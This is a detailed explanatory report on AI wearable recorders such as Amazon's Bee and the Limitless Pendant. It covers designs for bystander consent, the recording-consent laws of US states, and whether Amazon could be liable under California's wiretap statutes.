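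Nora could ask them, but by then the device may already have captured the test results. Asking would also reveal that she could hear their conversation. If they said no, she would have to stop recording Sam, who had agreed, or move to another table. Then she would have to ask whoever sat near her next.

Limitless deals with this by telling users to immediately delete any conversation they captured by accident, and not to record at all in places such as a bank or a doctor's office. It also tells them not to leave the Pendant recording all the time, which is nearly the opposite of how Amazon promotes the Frontier. These rules are sensible, but they depend on the user noticing that the device has picked up a stranger.

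### Keeping only the people who said yes

A recorder could instead discard recordings of anyone who hasn't agreed. In 2025, Bee promised to record only people who had consented aloud, according to PhoneArena's *Amazon just bought the $50 wearable that never stops listening*. It is unclear whether Bee ever built this. The permission prompt Amazon described at launch is a much weaker safeguard, because it relies on the user to ask for consent.

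Such a feature would have to separate the voices in a conversation, recognise that Sam had said yes, match his later speech to that voice, and keep only his words. To do this, the software would have to analyse every voice first, including those of people who would have refused. In *Before You Say It*, for example, the software transcribed all the speech before using a 20-second sample of the wearer's voice to label each utterance "User" or "Other".

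Analysing a voice for a few seconds and discarding it is still much less intrusive than keeping the words for years. The larger difficulty is remembering who agreed. If Bee keeps Sam's voiceprint, Nora doesn't have to ask him every time they meet, but Bee then holds a biometric record of him, which raises separate legal questions. If Bee deletes the voiceprint after each conversation, she has to ask him again each time.

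The software would also make mistakes, especially with short remarks and people talking over each other. And dropping Sam's voice wouldn't remove everything about him. If Nora says "So you're moving out in June?", her half of the conversation reveals his plans.

*LLAMAPIE* (2025), which describes an assistant that whispers advice through an earpiece, suggests letting people opt in or out based on the characteristics of their speech. *WSCoach* suggests using several microphones to pick out the user's speech by its direction. This could help bystanders without identifying them, but direction is hard to judge from microphones on a moving wrist.

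### What happened to Limitless

Limitless came closest to selling a recorder that required bystanders' consent. Liou's *Privacy with Limitless* described a planned "Consent Mode" for the company's Pendant, which would use voice identification to capture only people who had agreed aloud. Media reports in April 2024 said the mode would be off by default. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You* (2024), called this "a troubling signal about respect for privacy".

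Whether the mode is on by default matters a great deal, because users get a more complete record by leaving it off, and the people it protects can't turn it on. It is unclear whether customers ever received the mode. Limitless later instructed users to ask for consent themselves and to delete recordings of anyone who refuses, which would be mostly unnecessary if the software did this for them.

Limitless wrote a page for the people being recorded, which is more than many makers offer. But on that page, *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant*, Liou tells them that the company may use what it collects to train AI and that they should take any concerns to the person who recorded them.

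Meta has since bought Limitless. Siroker announced in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* that Pendant sales had ended on 5 December 2025 and that support for existing customers would continue throughout 2026. The service also left the European Union, the United Kingdom and several other markets. Siroker didn't give a reason, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether Consent Mode could have worked. Meta is now reportedly developing its own pendant (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta is developing an AI pendant*).

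### Announcements, pauses and processing on the phone

A spoken announcement at the start of a recording would give Sam a chance to object. It would work less well for the strangers, who would have to interrupt someone else's conversation to object. Wang and colleagues had 20 people evaluate 12 privacy technologies in paired interviews and found that signals people notice also disrupt what they are doing. Tools that let bystanders refuse made them responsible for defending themselves.

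Pausing by location requires no action from bystanders. Nora's phone could switch the recorder off whenever she entered a clinic, although it might not distinguish the clinic from the café downstairs. Pausing by topic would work anywhere, but the software would have to process at least the first sentence of a conversation to detect that it was about health. Accounts of Bee's 2025 plans differ on what would be paused. PhoneArena describes a pause in recording, while *Amazon acquires Bee, maker of AI wearable that records conversations* describes a pause in the AI's learning, in which case the transcript might remain.

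Processing everything on the phone would mainly make Nora's data more secure. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026) recommends on-device processing for security and, separately, visible indicators and opt-outs for bystanders. Local processing could still make consent easier to obtain, because "it never leaves my phone" is easy to understand, and the phone could drop unknown voices before sending anything to a server.

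Bee had hoped to move in this direction, but customers may not demand it. According to WashU's *How Alexa is listening*, Amazon has removed the Echo setting that kept voice commands off its servers, and said that very few people had used it.

### An opt-in design for cameras

Researchers have gone further with cameras. *See Me If You Can* (2026), from the German information-security research centre CISPA, presents a protocol for camera glasses that anonymises bystanders by default and restores their image only if they consent. In interviews with 18 wearers and bystanders, the bystanders considered this protection essential and wanted stronger anonymisation. Wearers appreciated the safeguards but found the results visually limiting, and wanted to turn the protection on only when a situation called for it.

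The study's 18 interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but the disagreement is still useful. A version that wearers switch on when they think it relevant would give the decision back to them, much like Limitless's Consent Mode.

*Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026) describes SITARA, a working prototype that shows the basic idea is feasible. SITARA blurs faces on the device at the moment of capture, can replace them with synthetic ones, and decrypts the originals only with consent. The equivalent for Bee would be to lock Sam's lines until he approved them from his own phone.

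That would probably frustrate Nora more than blurring frustrates a photographer, because a conversation with Sam's half missing may be useless, while a beach photo with blurred faces still shows the beach. Sam would also need an app, and the strangers would have no reason to install one. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the research, similarly calls extending consent tools from a device's user to bystanders "a separate design problem".

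### Takhshid's case for privacy frictions

The law could require makers to protect bystanders if they gain little from doing so themselves. Takhshid, a law professor, argues that privacy notices address customers, and that telling customers to behave responsibly shifts the burden away from the companies. She wants regulators to mandate "privacy frictions", noticeable steps that alert people to a device and give them a chance to object. These steps could vary by product. She cites as a precedent a 2009 bill in Congress that would have required phone cameras to make a shutter sound, though it never became law.

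Under her proposal, someone who gets proper notice and doesn't object is presumed to consent. She compares this to contracts inside a product's packaging, which courts sometimes enforce if the buyer had a reasonable chance to read the terms and return the product. She accepts that such notice can't amount to true consent to everything an AI device might do with the data.

Presumed consent would improve Sam's position, but it would also treat his polite silence as consent. It would do little for the strangers, because Takhshid limits her proposal to people whose information the device is seeking and excludes those with only "an incidental presence". She notes that Rewind, which later became Limitless, considered storing recordings only of people who opted in aloud. She thinks this could be effective friction, but asks how the device would handle children, whose ages it would have to guess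 from their voices.

Rewind's other idea was to store summaries instead of verbatim transcripts, as a good human note-taker would. Bee's free tier now gives users roughly that, but a summary can still record that Sam is looking for a flat, and nobody has to ask him first.

### Recorders as memory aids

One objection to frictions is that they make useful products worse. Takhshid concedes that they could be a nuisance to makers and users, but considers this a minor drawback compared with the privacy they preserve. She is probably right in the case of someone who wants help remembering to buy dish soap, one of Amazon's examples. The objection is stronger for people with serious memory problems.

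In *Black Mirror?*, Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,053 social media comments about the Looki L1, a wearable camera that turns daily life into a searchable archive. A substantial group of commenters thought such devices could help people with dementia, memory loss or ADHD. Others worried about covert recording and bystander consent. Some English-language commenters looked forward to using the record against partners or friends who denied what they had said, which gives Sam another reason to hesitate. The comments aren't evidence that the device helps patients.

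Amazon offers a Bee summary template for care plans, so it evidently expects some use of this kind. A person with memory loss might benefit greatly from a record of what the doctor said, but may also forget to ask for permission or forget that someone refused. Explaining the recorder could also mean disclosing a diagnosis to every new acquaintance, which is much harder than admitting to ordinary forgetfulness.

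Takhshid describes frictions as adjustable, so they could allow for this. Family members and carers could agree once, in advance, with a reminder every few months. The device could keep appointments and instructions while dropping most of what other people say. Strangers would still need protection, so the recorder could ignore unfamiliar voices by default. Such a user would lose fairly little at home, where most of the voices are familiar, but more at a first appointment with a new doctor, who could be asked to agree aloud beforehand.

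## When may a user in the United States legally record with Bee?

In most states, a user can legally capture their own conversation with a Bee device without asking the other person, but about a dozen states are stricter. Whether the user can legally capture bystanders' speech usually depends on whether those bystanders could reasonably expect privacy. Legislators wrote most of these laws with tape recorders and telephone taps in mind, so it is somewhat unclear how they apply to a device that keeps only text.

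### The federal rule

Federal law makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an oral communication. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* define "intercept" as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, and "contents" includes any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". Speech counts as an "oral communication" only if the speaker expects that nobody is intercepting it and the circumstances justify that expectation. This would normally include a whisper in a bedroom but not a shout across a stadium.

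Federal law lets Nora record her conversation with Sam, even if he doesn't know, because she is a party to it. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) makes an exception for a private person who is a party to the communication or has one party's prior consent.

She loses this exception if she records him "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act", such as blackmail. (A tort is a civil wrong that someone can sue over.) Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe this act as an independent wrong, meaning one separate from the recording itself. If the recording itself counted, almost any recording that broke a state's consent rule would break federal law too. A pending lawsuit against Granola, which makes an AI notetaker, tests this limit by arguing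 that violations of California law defeat the customer's consent.

The definitions also exempt hearing aids that restore someone's hearing to no better than normal, but not memory aids. A Bee user with dementia therefore has to follow the same rules as Nora.

### Counting the stricter states

State law can be stricter than federal law. *Explaining all-party consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about a dozen states require all-party consent, but that there is no official list. It compares a 2008 guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press with a September 2026 analysis by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Both list California, Connecticut, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, Nevada, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. The guide's twelfth state is Michigan, and the law firm's is Delaware.

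The lists differ because some states are hard to classify. A Michigan court interpreted the state's statute to let participants record their own conversations. Delaware has two conflicting laws. Nevada's supreme court read the state's statute to require everyone's consent for calls, although the statute looks like a one-party rule. Illinois rewrote its law in 2014 to cover secretly recorded private conversations.

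In some states, the rules also differ between phone calls and in-person conversations. Connecticut's all-party rule concerns phone calls, so a participant may record an in-person conversation without everyone's consent. In Oregon, which is on neither list, a participant can usually record a call but has to tell people before recording them in person. A Frontier owner and an Eclipse owner in the same state may therefore need to follow different rules.

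### California, Washington and Massachusetts

*Section 632* of the California Penal Code (2024) prohibits using "an electronic amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants to keep it among the participants. The section excludes public gatherings and any situation where the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a conversation can be confidential even if a speaker expects the other person to repeat it later.

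The Revised Code of Washington's *Privacy, Violating Right of* (2023) bans intercepting or recording a "private conversation" without first getting the consent of everyone engaged in it, but doesn't define "private". The Digital Media Law Project's *Washington Recording Law* lists the factors from *State v. Townsend* (2002) for deciding whether a conversation is private, including what the speakers intended, whether their expectation of privacy was reasonable, where they were, and whether anyone else was present.

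Massachusetts has the broadest rule of the three. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Interception of wire and oral communications*, nobody may use a device to "secretly hear" or "secretly record" speech without prior authority from all parties, even if the speech isn't private. Romano Law cites a 2007 appellate decision, *Commonwealth v. Manzelli*, that applied the rule in a public place. The statute also defines "contents" to include who was speaking and the fact that they spoke. Congress removed similar words from the federal definition in 1986. In Massachusetts, a Bee summary that recorded only that Sam had talked to his sister could therefore count as "contents" of their conversation.

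The penalties vary a good deal. The table includes New York because two of the cases below involve it.

| Law | Maximum criminal penalty for a first offence | What the person recorded can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | 5 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | Actual damages plus the violator's profits, or $10,000, or $100 a day, whichever is highest |
| California | 3 years in custody and $2,500 per violation | $5,000 per violation or three times actual damages, whichever is higher |
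| Washington | 364 days in jail and a $5,000 fine | Actual damages, or $100 a day up to $1,000, plus legal fees |
| Massachusetts | 5 years in prison and a $10,000 fine | Actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 a day, plus punitive damages and legal fees |
| New York | 4 years in prison | No set sum in the eavesdropping statute |

The federal fine comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, and the three-year maximum for California from Shouse Law, a criminal defence firm.

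A prosecutor is unlikely to charge Nora over a chat about novels. She has more reason to worry about a lawsuit after a divorce, a dispute at work or the end of a friendship. The text on FindLaw shows that Sam could seek $5,000 in California even if his actual damages were small, and Rijo notes that he wouldn't have to prove any harm. In Washington, he would have to claim that the recording had injured his business, his person or his reputation.

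An illegal transcript may also be useless in court. California and Washington restrict the use of illegal recordings as evidence, although the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the state's ban no longer applies in criminal cases. Siegler's doubts about using a Bee summary in the hotel dispute were therefore reasonable.

### Does turning speech into text count?

Nora could argue that she hasn't recorded anyone, because no recording exists. People may legally write down a conversation from memory, and Bee leaves her with something similar. This argument is probably weak under federal law and in Massachusetts, somewhat better in Washington, and best in California, though relying on it would be risky even there.

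Federal law can apply even if nothing is recorded, because it covers the "aural or other acquisition" of a communication's contents. A transcript or summary gives Nora the substance of what someone said. Before Congress added "or other" in 1986, she might have argued that acquiring speech as text wasn't "aural".

Deleting the audio afterwards probably doesn't help her either. In *United States v. Turk* (1976), a federal appeals court reasoned that someone who hides a recorder in a room acquires a conversation when the machine captures it, even if nobody plays the tape. Another appeals court held in *Noel v. Hall* (2009) that capturing or redirecting a call's contents in any way is an interception. By the same reasoning, a Bee device would acquire Sam's words as it sent them to Amazon's servers, before any deletion.

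The Massachusetts statute covers hearing as well as recording, and its definition of an intercepting device includes anything that can transmit or receive speech. A device with a microphone that sends speech to a server seems to fit that definition easily.

In Washington, the ban covers conversations that someone intercepts or records with a device "designed to record or transmit". In *Townsend*, a detective had saved emails and chat messages from a suspect. The state's supreme court treated saving them as recording, although it found that the suspect had given implied consent. The decision makes it harder to argue that only sound can be recorded, but it doesn't settle whether transcribing speech with software counts as recording, because those messages were text from the beginning.

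California's Section 632 doesn't define "record" or "recording device". Nora could argue that a recording device is one that preserves sound. Sam could reply that people have long used "record" to mean writing things down, and that Amazon describes a Bee user as starting "a recording". The ban on eavesdropping may not help Sam much, because Nora was part of the conversation, but it could help the strangers.

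Sam could also cite *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a case about someone who listened in on an extension phone. The California Supreme Court distinguished between a person who repeats a conversation later and an unannounced listener who hears it as it happens, and said that the listener could be a machine. Software that transcribes Sam as he talks is more like that listener than like Nora making notes afterward.

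It isn't clear that any court has decided this question for a recorder that deletes its audio. Bleicher and Landis discuss two cases about live transcription, *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* and *Chamberlain v. Granola*, both at an early stage in October 2026. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California allowed a claim over live transcription of customer-service calls to proceed, but the ruling was preliminary and concerned a different section of the state's law. All three cases are against companies, so a user's position could differ.

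### Washington's recorded announcement

In Washington, Nora can get consent by announcing to everyone in the conversation, "in any reasonably effective manner", that she is about to record or transmit it. If Sam hears this and keeps talking, the law treats him as having consented. But if she records the conversation, she must record the announcement too, and Bee deletes the audio.

If Nora has Bee Pro, her transcript may include a line such as "Just so you know, my wristband is taking notes." She has a good argument that this line satisfies the requirement to record the announcement. The requirement applies only if the transcript counts as a recording of the conversation, and if it does, it should also count as a recording of the announcement.

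A judge might still find the text inadequate, because the requirement presumably exists to provide proof. Audio would show that Nora spoke clearly and might capture Sam's reply. A transcript shows only the words, and the software may have assigned them to the wrong speaker. On Bee Basic she would have only the summary, which may leave out the announcement.

Nora can probably avoid the problem by getting Sam to agree to being recorded. An announcement is one way to establish consent, but the court in *Townsend* found consent without one. If Sam replies "sure", he has agreed, whether or not Bee keeps his answer. A text message from him agreeing to the recording before they meet would be better proof than anything in the Bee app.

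### Coffee in New York

New York makes "mechanical overhearing of a conversation" a crime. Under the definition on FindLaw, a person commits it when they are not present at a conversation and use a device to overhear or record it without the consent of at least one party. Nora is present and consents, so she can record Sam. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Reporter's Recording Guide* (2020) confirms that a party to an in-person conversation can lawfully record it.

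New York's recording law doesn't require Nora to tell Sam that she is recording, even if he would have objected. An employer's rules could still forbid recording at work, and federal law still prohibits recording for a criminal or tortious purpose. If Nora asks Sam first, as Bee's permission prompt instructs, she does more than New York's recording law requires.

### The same coffee in California

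In California, Nora needs Sam's consent to record their conversation if it is confidential. Whether it is confidential is less clear in a café than in a living room. The statute excludes conversations at a "public gathering", which two friends at a small table probably aren't, and conversations that the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering conversations in public places.

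The conversation may not be confidential while Sam talks loudly about novels with a waiter standing beside him, but it probably is if he leans in and talks about his marriage. Both could happen in the same hour, and Nora can't know in advance which parts will be confidential, so she would be wise to treat the whole conversation as if she needed permission to record it.

In California, a user should also ask for consent before she starts recording. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), a federal appeals court held that under another section of the state's privacy law, consent must come before recording starts. The case was about a website that recorded what visitors typed, but a judge could apply the same reasoning to speech. Bee's prompt appears when a recording starts, which may be a few seconds too late. In Washington, by contrast, a user who relies on an announcement has to start the device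 first so that the recording includes it.

### A call between the two states

Suppose Nora is in New York and uses an Eclipse to record a call with Sam, who is in California. New York defines wiretapping as recording by someone other than the sender or receiver, without the consent of either, so she breaks no law there. But California's law may still protect Sam.

In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), brokers in Georgia, a one-party state, had recorded calls with clients in California. The California Supreme Court applied California's rule but declined to award damages for past calls because the company might reasonably have relied on Georgia law. The company had many Californian clients. A court might be less willing to make a New Yorker defend a lawsuit in California over a call to a friend, but Nora can't count on that.

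Calls also have a stricter rule than in-person conversations. The California Penal Code's *Section 632.7* (2026) requires all parties' consent to record a call that involves a cellular or cordless phone, even if the call isn't confidential. An appeals court had limited the section to outsiders who record other people's calls. The law firm Paul Hastings explains that the California Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021) and held that the section also covers participants.

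Recording a call to plan a family vacation, Amazon's example for the Eclipse, could therefore be illegal even if nobody says anything private. If four relatives in California each won the minimum award for one violation, Nora would owe $20,000. If she were in California and Sam in New York, she should still ask for his consent, because she would be recording in an all-party state.

### The strangers at the next table

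Nora can't rely on one-party consent, because she isn't a party to the strangers' conversation. Whether she broke the law depends mainly on whether the strangers could reasonably expect privacy and on what she intended.

Federal law protects the strangers' talk about test results only if they had a justified expectation that nobody was intercepting it, however sensitive the subject. In *Kee v. City of Rowlett* (2001), which involved a police microphone at a grave, a federal appeals court considered how loudly people spoke, how close others were, what the speakers did to keep the conversation private, and whether a listener needed technology to hear them. If Nora can hear every word from her chair, the strangers probably have no federal claim. They would have a better one if they lowered their voices and the microphones picked up words she couldn't hear.

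State laws lead to different answers:

- In New York, the strangers would have to show that Nora was "not present" at their conversation, although she was sitting beside them. The Reporters Committee also cites an appellate ruling that people who talk where others can freely overhear may have no reasonable expectation of privacy.
- In California, the strangers' conversation may be confidential even in a restaurant. Shouse Law gives the example of someone using a laptop to record two patrons in "an intimate restaurant".
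- In Washington, a court would apply the *Townsend* factors, and the strangers' choice to talk near other people would count against them.
- In Massachusetts, they don't need to show an expectation of privacy. Nora didn't have their permission and they didn't know about the device, so she would mostly have to argue that she never meant to capture them.

That argument is plausible for someone who only wanted to record Sam. The federal and California laws require intent, and Massachusetts requires a "willful" act. Congress replaced "willfully" with "intentionally" in the federal statute in 1986, partly to make clear that accidentally receiving a communication isn't a crime. In *People v. Superior Court (Smith)* (1969), the California Supreme Court held, under an earlier version of the state's law, that switching on a recorder that happens to catch a confidential conversation isn't enough. The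 user must want to record such a conversation or be substantially certain that she will.

The defence gets weaker as the user learns what the device picks up. On her first day with the Frontier, Nora may not know that it can pick up conversation at the next table. After a month of finding strangers' remarks in her summaries, she would struggle to call another such recording an accident, especially if she returns to the same crowded café and leaves the device on.

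### A device that Nora leaves behind

Suppose Nora visits Sam at home with his permission to record. She takes off the Frontier, leaves it on his kitchen table, and goes out to buy milk. Sam's partner comes in, and the couple discuss whether they can afford the new apartment. The device is still running because the room hasn't been silent long enough to trigger the timer.

Nora is no longer a participant, so her consent doesn't count. New York's definition fits this case much better than the café case, because she is plainly "a person not present". According to the New York State Senate's *Eavesdropping* (2014), the offence is a class E felony. Nora's case is also very close to that of the hidden recorder in *Turk*.

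Sam and his partner have a strong claim to privacy, since they are at home and believe nobody else can hear them. They don't lose it just because devices with microphones are common. In *Huff v. Spaw* (2015), a man accidentally called a colleague from the phone in his pocket, and the colleague listened while he talked to his wife in a hotel room. A federal appeals court held that he had lost his expectation of privacy because he knew such calls could happen and took no precautions. His wife kept hers, even though she knew he carried a phone. Sam's partner, who may not know what a Frontier is, is in a similar position to the wife.

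Sam agreed earlier to a recording, but only of his conversation with Nora. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that an employee who accepted monitoring of her sales calls had not accepted monitoring of her personal calls. Nora might have a better argument if Sam noticed the light, understood it and kept talking. His partner's knowledge would also matter in an all-party state.

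Nora probably didn't commit the crime of interception if she forgot the device, but she probably did if she left it there to find out what Sam says about her. It makes no difference that Bee deleted the audio before she came back.

Nora could also get into trouble for what she does with the text. Federal law separately bans people from using or disclosing the contents of an illegally intercepted communication if they know, or have reason to know, where the information came from. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1050* says a person can meet the knowledge requirement if the fact was reasonably foreseeable. An accidental capture may fall outside this ban because the original interception wasn't illegal. Nora would still be wise to delete the conversation as soon as she realises what it is, and to tell Sam.

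### Is a light or a spoken notice enough?

A light helps Nora legally only if people see and understand it, and the limited evidence suggests that many wouldn't. In California, Section 632 doesn't apply to an individual if all parties know that person is recording. Sam therefore has to know that Nora is recording, but he doesn't have to agree to it. He wouldn't know if he mistook her lit wristband for a fitness tracker.

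Massachusetts courts also focus on knowledge. In *Commonwealth vs. Michael J. Hyde* (2001), a driver secretly taped the police officers who stopped his car. The state's highest court upheld his conviction and said he could have avoided the problem by telling them or holding the recorder in plain sight. The Boston Bar Association's *Secretly Recording Public Officials* describes a later case, *Curtatone v. Barstool Sports* (2021), in which an interviewer lied about who he was but recorded openly. The court held that the recording wasn't secret. A Frontier in plain sight is a harder case than a tape recorder, because people may see the device without realising what it does.

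In Washington, people gathering news for the media have consent if the recorder is "readily apparent or obvious to the speakers". Since legislators limited this rule to journalists, Nora probably can't rely on a light alone. A court could still find implied consent if Sam clearly knew about the recording and kept talking.

Even when a recorder makes a sound, people can dispute whether it gave enough notice. In *Smith v. LoanMe*, the company's system beeped three seconds into the call. The trial judge considered this sufficient notice, but the California Supreme Court didn't decide whether it was.

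A clear spoken notice is much safer. If Nora says "My wristband turns what we say into text, and I keep the text" before she starts, and Sam goes on talking, she has a strong defence in California and Massachusetts. In Washington she should also make sure the transcript includes the notice, or get his answer in writing. The Justice Department's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* says consent under federal law can also be express or implied. She would have to repeat the notice for anyone who joined later.

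Bishop reports that Amazon reminds users to ask permission, but it is unclear whether Bee's terms require them to, as Limitless did for its Pendant. Amazon hasn't said that the reminder changes with the user's location. If Nora asks Sam and he agrees, she can usually record him legally. Ignoring the reminder could hurt her in court, because if she had dismissed it hundreds of times, she couldn't easily claim that she never thought to ask.

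## Can Amazon itself be liable to people who were recorded?

Amazon may be liable, at least in California and Illinois. Someone who was recorded could sue the person who recorded them, but Amazon has far more money, and its software interprets speech while the speaker is still talking. Federal judges in California have allowed several lawsuits to proceed on the theory that a company whose AI transcribes a conversation is an uninvited listener. Those rulings are preliminary and concern other companies, and Bee's encryption gives Amazon a defence that those companies don't appear to have raised.

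### The uninvited listener

Section 631 of the California Penal Code makes it illegal to read a communication in transit, or try to learn its "contents or meaning", without the consent of everyone involved. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, treats this as one of four bans in the section. The other three cover tapping a telephone line, using information from an illegal interception, and helping someone else do any of these things.

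Section 631 exempts participants in a conversation. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call and played it to other people. A California appeals court held that he hadn't broken the section, because "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation". In *Ribas*, the extension-phone case, the listener could be liable even though one of the callers had asked for someone to listen in. Sam's claim against Amazon therefore depends largely on whether a court treats the company like the tape recorder in *Rogers* or the extra listener in *Ribas*.

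Much of Section 631 is about telephone lines, and it is unclear whether it covers two people talking across a table. Sam could argue that his words were in transit once Nora's phone sent them to Amazon, but Amazon could reply that it was the intended recipient. Section 632, which bans eavesdropping and recording, expressly covers people talking in each other's presence, so Sam would probably sue under both.

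Amazon's own advertising would help a plaintiff who was recorded on a call. He has to show that the company acquired the words as the speaker sent them, and Amazon says it processes audio "in real time". Amazon uses that phrase to reassure customers that no recording is kept, but it also supports the claim that Amazon intercepted the call.

### Ambriz v. Google and the two readings

Courts disagree about when a software company becomes a third party. Under the "extension" reading, the company is only its customer's tool unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the "capability" reading, it is a third party if it can use the data that way, whether or not it does.

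*Ambriz* involved Google software that answers customer-service calls or helps human agents by transcribing the call and suggesting replies. The callers said they hadn't agreed to Google's involvement. Google replied that it only supplied a software tool to its business clients and was not "an unauthorized third-party ..." (quoted by the law firm FBT Gibbons).

The judge adopted the capability reading in February 2025, and ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains why. Section 631 separately bans using intercepted information, and that ban would be redundant if the other bans also required proof of use. Google's terms let it use call data for its own purposes if the business client gave permission, which was enough to suggest capability. The judge also rejected the argument that the software did the listening and isn't a "person",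 because Google is legally a person and acted through its software.

Other cases have mostly turned on what the company could do, or said it did, with the data:

| Case | What the software did | The company's own use of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Graham v. Noom* (2021) | Replayed visitors' clicks and typing on a website | None alleged | Tool |
| *Yockey v. Salesforce* (2023) | Ran customer-service chats | None that the complaint could show | Claim failed |
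| *Yockey v. Salesforce* (2024) | The same | Training AI and improving products | Third party |
| *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024) | Recorded and analysed calls to Capital One, a bank | Terms allowed it to develop Amazon's AI | Third party |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025) | Took pizza orders by phone | Improving its software and advertising | Third party |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* (2025) | Spotted phrases and judged callers' mood | Its own purposes | Third party |

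These courts were deciding whether a complaint could proceed, so a "third party" finding means only that the plaintiff had alleged enough. Even under the capability reading, a plaintiff must allege some facts, as the first *Yockey* ruling shows. *Valencia* (described in Holland & Knight, 2026) matters for the café because the court applied the capability reading to "eavesdropping", the word that section 632 uses.

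### Amazon's case for being a tool

Under the extension reading, Amazon has a strong argument as long as Nora keeps Bee's connections switched off, because Bee then works much like a tape recorder that also transcribes. She decides when to record, her phone supplies the key, and the text ends up in her account. If the encryption works as described, nobody at Amazon can read that text.

Amazon can also argue that it lacks the capability to use the text. In *Gladstone*, the judge pointed out that there was "no evidence" that Amazon's call software was incapable of using the data for another purpose. Bee Private Compute could supply that evidence if the approved server software can't pass conversations to Amazon and the phone rejects any other software. Amazon could then say that Bee can't do what Google's terms allowed Google to do.

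Amazon may not be able to win on that argument at the start of a case, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss the case at that stage has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. A complaint could allege that Amazon controls the server software, the phone app and the data centre, and Amazon would have trouble disproving this without producing the code and audit reports that it doesn't publish. Amazon might therefore have to pay to fight the case even if it eventually wins because of the encryption.

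Sam would reply that Amazon could change the software. But if that were enough, the capability reading would cover every company that updates its products, and the first *Yockey* ruling suggests that judges want something more specific.

### The case against Amazon

Sam's best evidence is the shopping connection. If Nora switches it on and the novel he recommended appears on her Amazon homepage, Amazon has used his words to try to sell a book. This could satisfy even the stricter extension reading. Amazon would say that the software only did what Nora asked. That is true, but unlike the maker of a tape recorder, Amazon can earn money from what Sam said, because it keeps a share of the sale.

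The Alexa+ connection is weaker evidence. When Nora asks which book Sam suggested, Amazon acts much like a tool by answering her question. Sam has a stronger argument if Amazon then uses that exchange to shape Nora's recommendations, and its general statements about Alexa suggest it might.

Sam might not need to show that Nora gave Amazon permission to use the data. In *Ambriz*, Google could use the data only with its client's permission, and the judge still found that Google was capable of using it. Nora can give Amazon a similar permission in her settings. Sam could also cite Amazon's general Privacy Notice, which allows the company to use personal information to develop AI, although Amazon could point to its narrower promises about Bee.

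He could also rely on *Ribas*, where the court said the unannounced listener might be a machine. On that view, it matters little that Amazon's staff can't read the transcript, because Amazon's software has already processed and summarised the conversation.

For conversations that stay inside the encrypted system, Amazon probably has the stronger argument under the extension reading and a reasonable chance of winning under the other reading. Its position is much worse under both readings once the shopping connection is on.

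A ruling against Amazon could also expose Nora to liability. Section 631 doesn't treat her as wiretapping her own conversation, but its fourth ban covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" an interceptor. If Amazon is a third party, Sam could accuse Nora of helping it intercept the conversation.

The strangers at the next table could argue that the tool reading doesn't protect Amazon from their claims, because it depends on the customer being part of the conversation and Nora isn't part of theirs. Amazon would probably respond that it didn't intend to record them, since it didn't choose the café and designed the noise filter to separate the user's conversation from the background. Like Nora's, that defence would weaken if strangers' remarks kept appearing in summaries.

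### Brewer v. Otter.ai

The best-known lawsuit over AI notetaking is against Otter.ai, whose software transcribes online meetings. Justin Brewer, a Californian, filed it in federal court on 15 August 2025. According to LAist, he mainly alleged that Otter by default didn't ask everyone in a meeting for permission and didn't tell them it would use the recordings to improve its AI. Brewer said he had been in a confidential conversation and felt that Otter had "severely invaded" his privacy.

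Driscoll (2025) points out in *When AI Listens Too Closely* that Brewer wasn't an Otter customer. He was in Sam's position, but in a meeting rather than a café. In his *Class Action Complaint* (2025), Brewer requested a jury trial on behalf of everyone in a similar situation. He brought claims under federal wiretap and computer-fraud laws and California's privacy law, according to MLex's *US class action accuses Otter of illegally recording virtual meetings* (2025). Jasper and Michael Walker sued Otter over voiceprints 11 days later. The consolidated case, *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, includes both kinds of claim.

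Otter argued that it only provided a service at the direction of the account holder or meeting host, which is the tool defence again. It also argued that the plaintiffs hadn't suffered any injury and, according to MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims* (2026), hadn't plausibly alleged that they disclosed anything private.

In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee rejected most of this. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that the federal and California wiretap claims and the Illinois voiceprint claim survived. The judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims but let the plaintiffs try again. Several plaintiffs also failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). A Bee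 bystander who said nothing sensitive might have the same problem.

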